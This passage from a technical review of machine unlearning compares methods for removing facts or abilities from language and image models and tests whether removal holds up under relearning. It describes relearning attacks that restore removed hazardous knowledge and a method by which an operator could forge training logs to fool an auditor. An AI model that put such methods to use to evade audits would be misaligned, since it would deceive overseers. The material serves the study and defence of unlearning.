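Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to prefer one response over another. All three methods that used false answers made the model hallucinate much more on unrelated subjects. The apparent improvement from refusals may be misleading, because Ye and colleagues suspect that HaluEval gives higher scores to models that refuse too often. On a Mistral model, refusals made the score slightly worse.

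The measure of damage to retained knowledge is rougher, because a method that forgets more may have to do more damage for each further point of forgetting. AltPO had one of the higher values but also forgot the most.

Ye and colleagues attribute part of this drawback to contradictions in the training data. If one false passage gives Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another gives it as Tokyo, their gradients pull the weights in different directions. Gradients opposed each other in nearly half of the pairs of false passages, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true ones. When the researchers gave each person a single consistent false biography, the opposing pairs almost disappeared and forget accuracy fell from 49% to 38%, while retain accuracy stayed at about 57%. Mixing in even 10% of the contradictory passages removed the benefit.

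Consistent data reduces the harm to performance on retained data from about 0.80 to 0.65 by their own measure, which is still roughly twice the harm from NPO. They did not test CiPO, which pairs its invented answers with a separate loss on retained data, or measure whether consistent biographies reduce hallucination.

### Lowering the probability of the forgotten token

A more modest approach changes only the part of the original model's distribution that reveals the removed fact. *UNDIAL* (2024) subtracts a constant γ from the logit of each token in the removed text, then distils the model toward the resulting probabilities. If the original model gives the forgotten token a probability of 0.90 and two alternatives 0.06 and 0.04, then γ = 5 changes these to 0.06, 0.57 and 0.38. The alternatives keep their relative proportions, so the method assumes that a model that had never learned the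 fact would give the original model's next-best guesses. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) also alters the logits, but uses them to build a preferred and a dispreferred distribution for preference training.

UNDIAL lowers the probability of every token in the removed text, including ordinary words. SHRED does this only for the half with the lowest probabilities under the original model, since names, dates and other specific details are usually harder to predict than grammar. Its target distribution sets the probability of each of these tokens to zero and keeps the original distribution at the other positions. The loss is KL(target ‖ p_new) at every position, computed over the target's most likely tokens. The unchanged positions help preserve the model's general abilities, so SHRED needs no retain set.

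Hu and colleagues compared SHRED with retrained models. On a set of news articles, SHRED reduced the model's overlap with the removed text from 0.58 to 0.20, close to the retrained model's 0.21. But it also lowered the model's score on questions about retained articles from 0.55 to 0.39, while the retrained model stayed at 0.55. SHRED did better on Hubble, a benchmark with 8-billion-parameter models pretrained from scratch with and without the forget set. It reduced overlap on facts about people from 1.00 to 0.11, compared with 0.12 for the retrained model, and general knowledge did not decline.

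The original model's next-best guesses can still depend on the removed data. When prompted for the invented author's birth date, the SHRED model gave March 25, 1951. Hu and colleagues count this as successful forgetting, although the year is correct. They offer a variant that also removes the most likely alternatives, for cases where rewordings must also be forgotten.

Xu and colleagues make a different assumption, which is that an ignorant model would be uncertain. They found that the original model's predictions were more spread out for made-up facts than for ones it knew. Their method, KARU, uses reinforcement learning. They show that minimising the ideal KL divergence amounts to giving each token v a reward of

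−log(p_new(v) / p_retrained(v))

Because p_retrained is unknown, the method uses only the expected sign, which is −1 for tokens that express the fact and +1 for refusal tokens. A second term spreads out the distribution wherever the fact would appear. This term has no stopping point, although the made-up facts could have been used to set one.

On RWKU, KARU reduced overlap with the removed answers from 76.9 to 22.6, compared with 32.5 for the best earlier method of the same kind. Scores on related facts that the model should retain fell from 87.6 to 71.1, about as much as with the earlier method.

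### Restoring the earlier distribution

An operator who has a copy of the model from before it learned the removed facts doesn't need to guess what an ignorant model would say. Yang and Yeung tested this with the small models and made-up facts they used to measure variation between retraining runs. Each base model learned four facts to forget and four to keep, and the retrained model learned only the four to keep. The facts to keep are necessary because without them the base model would be a perfect solution.

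Two of the methods try to restore the old distribution:

- **KL reversion** distils the model toward the base model's outputs on the forget facts and toward its own earlier outputs on the retained ones.
- **Task-vector negation** trains a copy of the base model on the forget facts alone and subtracts a multiple of the resulting change in weights, much as Model State Arithmetic does.

At similar levels of forgetting, these models had a KL divergence of about 2 to 4 from the retrained model. Gradient ascent and NPO ended at 5 to 7, even after a search over 32 combinations of settings, because they made the removed answers far less likely than retraining did. On TOFU, KL reversion reached about 0.1, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 for gradient ascent and NPO.

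The comparison that seems to clearly favor matching a reference distribution tested models on the same wordings used in training. On new wordings, the models that had looked close enough to the retrained one had not unlearned the facts. Their loss was on average 2.82 nats lower than for facts they had never learned, a factor of about 17 in probability. KL reversion, gradient ascent and NPO mainly suppressed the wordings used in training, and 77% to 87% of the models they produced failed a test on new ones. Methods that edit the weights directly, such as task-vector negation, carried over to new wordings but damaged the facts that were meant to be kept.

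Only 38 of 820 unlearned models met the tolerances that Yang and Yeung based on differences between retraining runs. The most successful method, which switches off selected weights, passed 16% of the time. Task-vector negation, NPO and gradient ascent each passed 4% of the time, and KL reversion never did. A correct target was not enough, because training a model to match it on a few wordings did not make the model match it on others. The experiments cover only four facts at a time and models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so results might improve with more varied training questions or larger models.

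### Certifying removal without a retrained model

Most operators have no retrained model, so Yang and Yeung also looked for a test that doesn't need one. It compares the forgotten facts with invented facts that no model has learned. If the unlearned model predicts the forgotten facts better than the invented ones, it has retained some knowledge of them. On models whose status they knew, the test rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained one in 44.

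Passing the test does not prove that the knowledge was removed. The researchers subtracted 10 from the original model's logits for the answers it was meant to forget, which applies UNDIAL's target as a filter and leaves the knowledge intact. In 12 of the 45 cases, this model still passed every test that relied only on its outputs.

The test can also reject a model that has unlearned the data correctly. In TOFU, a retrained model can partly predict the removed answers from the style of the remaining ones, and its loss is between 0.5 and 2 on these, compared with about 8 on new questions of the same kind. A perfectly unlearned model would therefore seem to have been trained on the removed answers, and the test rejected every candidate.

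Yang and Yeung prove that this problem is general. Suppose two situations look identical to the tester, but in one the retained data imply the forgotten fact. The retrained model's loss then differs between the two, and no rule based on what the tester sees can pick the right candidate in both. The proof assumes that no candidate is right in both situations, and it does not cover testers who can inspect the weights or know how the operator trained the model.

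### Whether refusal counts as unlearning

Yoon and colleagues reserve the term "unlearning" for matching a retrained model. They classify refusal training as a way of controlling outputs, training on false answers as knowledge editing, and methods that spread out the model's predictions as obfuscation. In their view, none of these methods aims to remove the influence of a specific set of data.

They argue that the difference matters most when the data taught the model a general skill. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to remove it. The model could refuse every question in that dataset and still be better at other problems because it was trained on the data. A model retrained without the data would not have this improvement. Tests that count only wrong answers or refusals on the forget set would not detect the difference,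 and they also penalise a model that answers correctly using data it was allowed to keep.

Refusal is a reasonable target when the aim is to prevent disclosure. A retrained model may still reveal a private fact if another document contains it, or may invent something worse. In tests by Peleg and colleagues, two models unlearned with older methods answered a question about Britney Spears with made-up scandals, while one unlearned with JensUn++ declined to answer. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop discussing their medical history would probably prefer the refusal. Yoon and colleagues accept that preventing disclosure is often enough, but they object to presenting it as evidence that the data no longer influence the model.

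Yoon and colleagues also respond to the complaint that nobody can retrain a frontier model for each paper. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls such training infeasible for small and medium-sized labs. Yoon and colleagues would accept a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the data, if researchers say what it stands for. They would even accept "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers, if each qualifier came with a definite guarantee.

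Some methods would be hard to classify even with stricter terms. Prenkaj and colleagues leave a model's weights unchanged and add small modules that switch off selected neurons when a question concerns the forget set. On TOFU, a statistical test showed no significant difference between this model and one trained without the forget set. The method could count as approximate unlearning under an output-based definition, but Yoon and colleagues class methods that leave the weights unchanged as external filters.

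## Whether matching outputs removes the knowledge

Methods that train toward a reference distribution rely on the assumption that a model has forgotten the forget set once its outputs match those of a model retrained without it. A relearning test checks this by briefly training both the unlearned and the retrained model again and comparing how fast the removed ability returns. If it returns much faster in the unlearned model, that model's weights still contain information that was not visible in its outputs.

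### Equal outputs and unequal relearning

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues ran this test under conditions that favour output matching, because they trained small language models themselves and could copy a real retrained model instead of estimating its outputs. The first task was to remove Korean from a 100-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The retrained model had seen only the English. The second task was to remove multiplication and division from a 300-million-parameter model that had learned all four arithmetic operations. The retrained model for this task had learned only addition and subtraction.

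For each task, they trained two students to reproduce the retrained model's output probabilities on both the retained and removed kinds of data. One student started as the original model and the other started from random weights. The KL divergence from the retrained model fell almost to zero for both. They then fine-tuned both students and the retrained model for 500 steps on Korean or on multiplication and division. They repeated this at ten learning rates and, at each step, judged each model by the rate that restored the most.

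The student that started as the original model regained the removed ability quickly in both tasks, while the student that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the retrained model. The difference appeared at every learning rate. Since both students had the same teacher and ended with almost the same outputs, the most likely explanation is that the first student kept useful structure from its original weights.

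A model with two weights shows how matching outputs can leave removed knowledge easy to relearn. The model predicts u · v · x, and the removed example has input 1 and target 4. The original model has u = 4 and v = 1, so it predicts the target correctly. A fresh model starts at u = 0.2 and v = 0.1. If a retrained model would output 0, both models can be trained toward that output in very small steps. This training leaves u² − v² unchanged, so the original model ends at u = 3.87 and v = 0, and the fresh model at u = 0.17 and v = 0. Both now predict 0 for every input, but a single relearning step on the removed example, with a learning rate of 0.05, raises the original model's prediction to 3.0 and the fresh model's to only 0.006.

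Matching the outputs set v to zero and left u almost unchanged. More training toward the same target would not move u further, because the gradient is zero once the outputs match. Lee and colleagues did not identify what corresponds to u in their language models.

### Relearning without the removed data

Any model can learn the forget set by training on it, so the test above can only compare how quickly models learn it. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that doesn't use the removed examples. The researchers removed 500 unusual pictures of airplanes from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned the model on the retain set alone for ten passes.

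A model retrained without the 500 pictures classified just under half of them correctly, both before and after fine-tuning. Several unlearning methods also brought accuracy down to around 50%, but fine-tuning raised it to nearly 100%. The methods that failed included SCRUB and random labels redrawn at every step. NegGrad+, which works from loss gradients, failed too, so the problem is not limited to methods that match a reference.

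The result depended on the forget set. When Siddiqui and colleagues removed typical or randomly chosen pictures, the retrained model still classified nearly all of them correctly, so the test did not distinguish between the methods. Many of the experiments on image classifiers use random forget sets and would not detect this failure. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also describes forgotten content returning in language models after fine-tuning on harmless data that does not contain it.

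The methods that resisted relearning best had moved the weights furthest from the original model. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried two methods of increasing that distance, one that added random noise to every weight and then trained on the retain set, and one that directly rewarded distance from the original weights. Both made relearning much harder, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy. Distance can't fully explain the resistance, since weights can move a long way in directions unrelated to the forget set. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that unlearning should concentrate the change in the weights that matter most for the removed data and avoid those that matter for the rest.

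### Distilling into fresh or damaged weights

One remedy, suggested by the student that started from random weights, is to suppress the ability with an ordinary unlearning method and then train a new model from random weights to copy the suppressed model's outputs. The new model does not inherit the suppressed model's weights.

Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, training toward uniform outputs, and RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction. In every case the new model relearned more slowly than the suppressed one, and in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained model. RMU did worst on arithmetic, probably because it produced a poor teacher. Its accuracy was 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the model trained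 toward uniform outputs.

Training the new model takes about as many steps as training the original did, so this saves little computation over retraining, but it needs less labelling. Retraining requires someone to find everything in the training data that teaches the unwanted ability, while the unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of the data.

To reduce the computation, Lee and colleagues proposed UNDO, which damages the suppressed model's weights instead of replacing them:

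w_damaged = (1 − α) · w_suppressed + α · β · noise

Distillation from the suppressed model then repairs the damage. The weights are unchanged when α = 0, and the student starts from random weights when α and β are both 1. A larger α made relearning harder but lengthened the repair, while β had much less effect. For Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At α = 0.6, the repair took about 35% of the original training data for the language task and 20% for arithmetic.

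At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a retrained model did, using a reported 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining. That figure appears to count training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher. A forward pass takes roughly a third as much computation as a full training step, so the real saving is smaller and could disappear at 80%.

UNDO was less successful on a model that Lee and colleagues had not trained themselves. They applied it to Gemma-2-2B and tested the result on WMDP, which has multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. With α = 0.25, relearning became slower in every configuration, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about five points. The overall trade-off was no better than that of other methods designed to resist relearning. With α = 0.6, which had worked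 on the small models, MMLU accuracy ended at 25%, no better than guessing among four answers. They attribute this to too little repair, because they could distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Gemma had trained on. A developer with the original data and more computing power might do better, but nobody has yet shown this for a large model.

### Why weights alone cannot prove removal

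Even if outputs can match while the weights still hold the removed ability, comparing the finished weights cannot prove removal, because training on other data can produce the same ones. Thudi and colleagues show that an operator can also forge records of training. Suppose an operator logs every checkpoint and every batch, and an auditor repeats some of the steps to check that each batch leads from one checkpoint to the next. The auditor has to tolerate small errors, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

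An operator who wants to fake a removal can exploit this tolerance. For each batch that contains the removed example, the operator draws many batches without it and chooses the one whose update lands closest to the next recorded checkpoint. The operator then lists the substitute batch in the log and leaves the model unchanged.

This works better with large batches, because a batch's update is an average. If the updates from single examples have a total variance of σ², the update from a random batch of b examples differs from the overall mean by ε or more with a probability of at most

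σ² / (bε²)

With σ² = 1, b = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, a random batch is more than 0.1 from the mean at most 1% of the time, so two random batches are within 0.2 of each other at least 98% of the time. Thudi and colleagues tested the attack on a small network for handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, the substitutes came within about 0.000001 of the recorded checkpoint. They conclude that an outsider has to audit the procedure itself. They suggest using cryptographic proofs of computation, but note that these don't stop the operator from computing with substitute data.

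Later work disputes how practical the attack is. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same step. These conditions held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled, including ones the earlier method would have counted as forgeable. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since one side requires an exact match and the other allows a small error.

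In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much error an auditor should allow. Repeating a training step for the digit network on the same type of processor gave differences of about 0.00000001, a hundredth of the error Thudi and colleagues had reached. When an attacker had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the ordinary noise at standard precision. An auditor who knows the noise level would therefore catch these forgeries.

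This reply is weaker for low-precision number formats, where replacing one example in a batch of 100 sometimes produced an error no larger than the noise. A deletion request may well concern a single example, though the attacker would still have to succeed every time that example appeared in training. The reply also depends on the auditor knowing which hardware the operator used, because repeating an honest log on another type of processor gave differences of up to 0.000001, about the size of the forging errors that Thudi and colleagues reported.

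*The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that a randomly drawn example is extremely unlikely to work as a substitute unless someone has engineered the data for that purpose. *zkUnlearner* (2025) follows the call for auditing by proposing a system of cryptographic proofs designed to resist forged batches.

These replies make audited training logs more credible, but they do not help an outsider who receives only the final model. The forging argument is about proving how a model was trained, though, and that matters less to someone worried about what the model can do, because two models with identical weights answer every query identically and relearn at the same speed, whatever data produced them.

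### Choosing a criterion for each purpose

If the aim is privacy from people who can only query the model, matching the retrained model's outputs is enough, because outputs are all they see. The match has to hold for any input they might send. Yang and Yeung's language models would not meet this standard, because they passed on the wordings used in unlearning but failed on new ones. Customers who can fine-tune the model also have more than query access, since they can run their own relearning test.

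Matching a retrained model's outputs exactly may not protect a deleted record if people decide what to delete after seeing a published model. *Forget Unlearning* shows that such decisions make the records depend on one another, so the remaining data can still contain information about the deleted data.

An operator who releases the weights needs a stricter criterion. The unlearned model should respond to further training much as a retrained model would, even when that training uses only retained data. An (ε, δ) guarantee covers this, because the same limits apply after someone fine-tunes both models in the same way. Without such a guarantee, the operator has to rely on relearning tests, preferably on examples that a retrained model would get wrong.

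Released weights may also reveal removed knowledge without any training. Siddiqui and colleagues cite earlier work in which storing a language model's weights with fewer bits brought unlearned knowledge back. They suspect that unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding undid the change. Their own image classifiers did not have this problem.

Removing a dangerous ability is a different task, because no particular forget set defines it. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model that must not help people make bombs. Someone has to decide whether the restriction covers only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. Retraining without one collection of documents is the wrong standard, since the model may learn the same thing from other documents. A better standard is a model trained with the whole subject filtered out, though even that model could learn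 the subject later.

The most useful measure is therefore how much data and computation it takes to restore the ability. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes the delay before a model relearns as a general measure of unlearning. A longer delay is always better when the goal is to remove a dangerous ability, but when the goal is to imitate a retrained model, the delay should be neither shorter nor longer than that model's.

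Low accuracy immediately after unlearning is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), negative preference optimisation lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP to 26%, about the level of guessing. Three passes of relearning raised it to 51%, and in a separate test, relearning on 60 samples raised it to 63%. With an added method meant to make relearning harder, accuracy after 60 samples was 36%. Refusal training has the same weakness if an attacker can fine-tune the refusals away.

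Testers also need to try more than one attack. Lee and colleagues found that the RepNoise method held up fairly well against most of their attacks, but was much weaker against one that slightly shrank and perturbed the weights before relearning. They also note that another method, TAR, resisted most of the attacks its developers tried, but a few completely restored the removed ability. When Siddiqui and colleagues applied TAR to image classifiers that had already unlearned the airplane pictures, it added no resistance to relearning.
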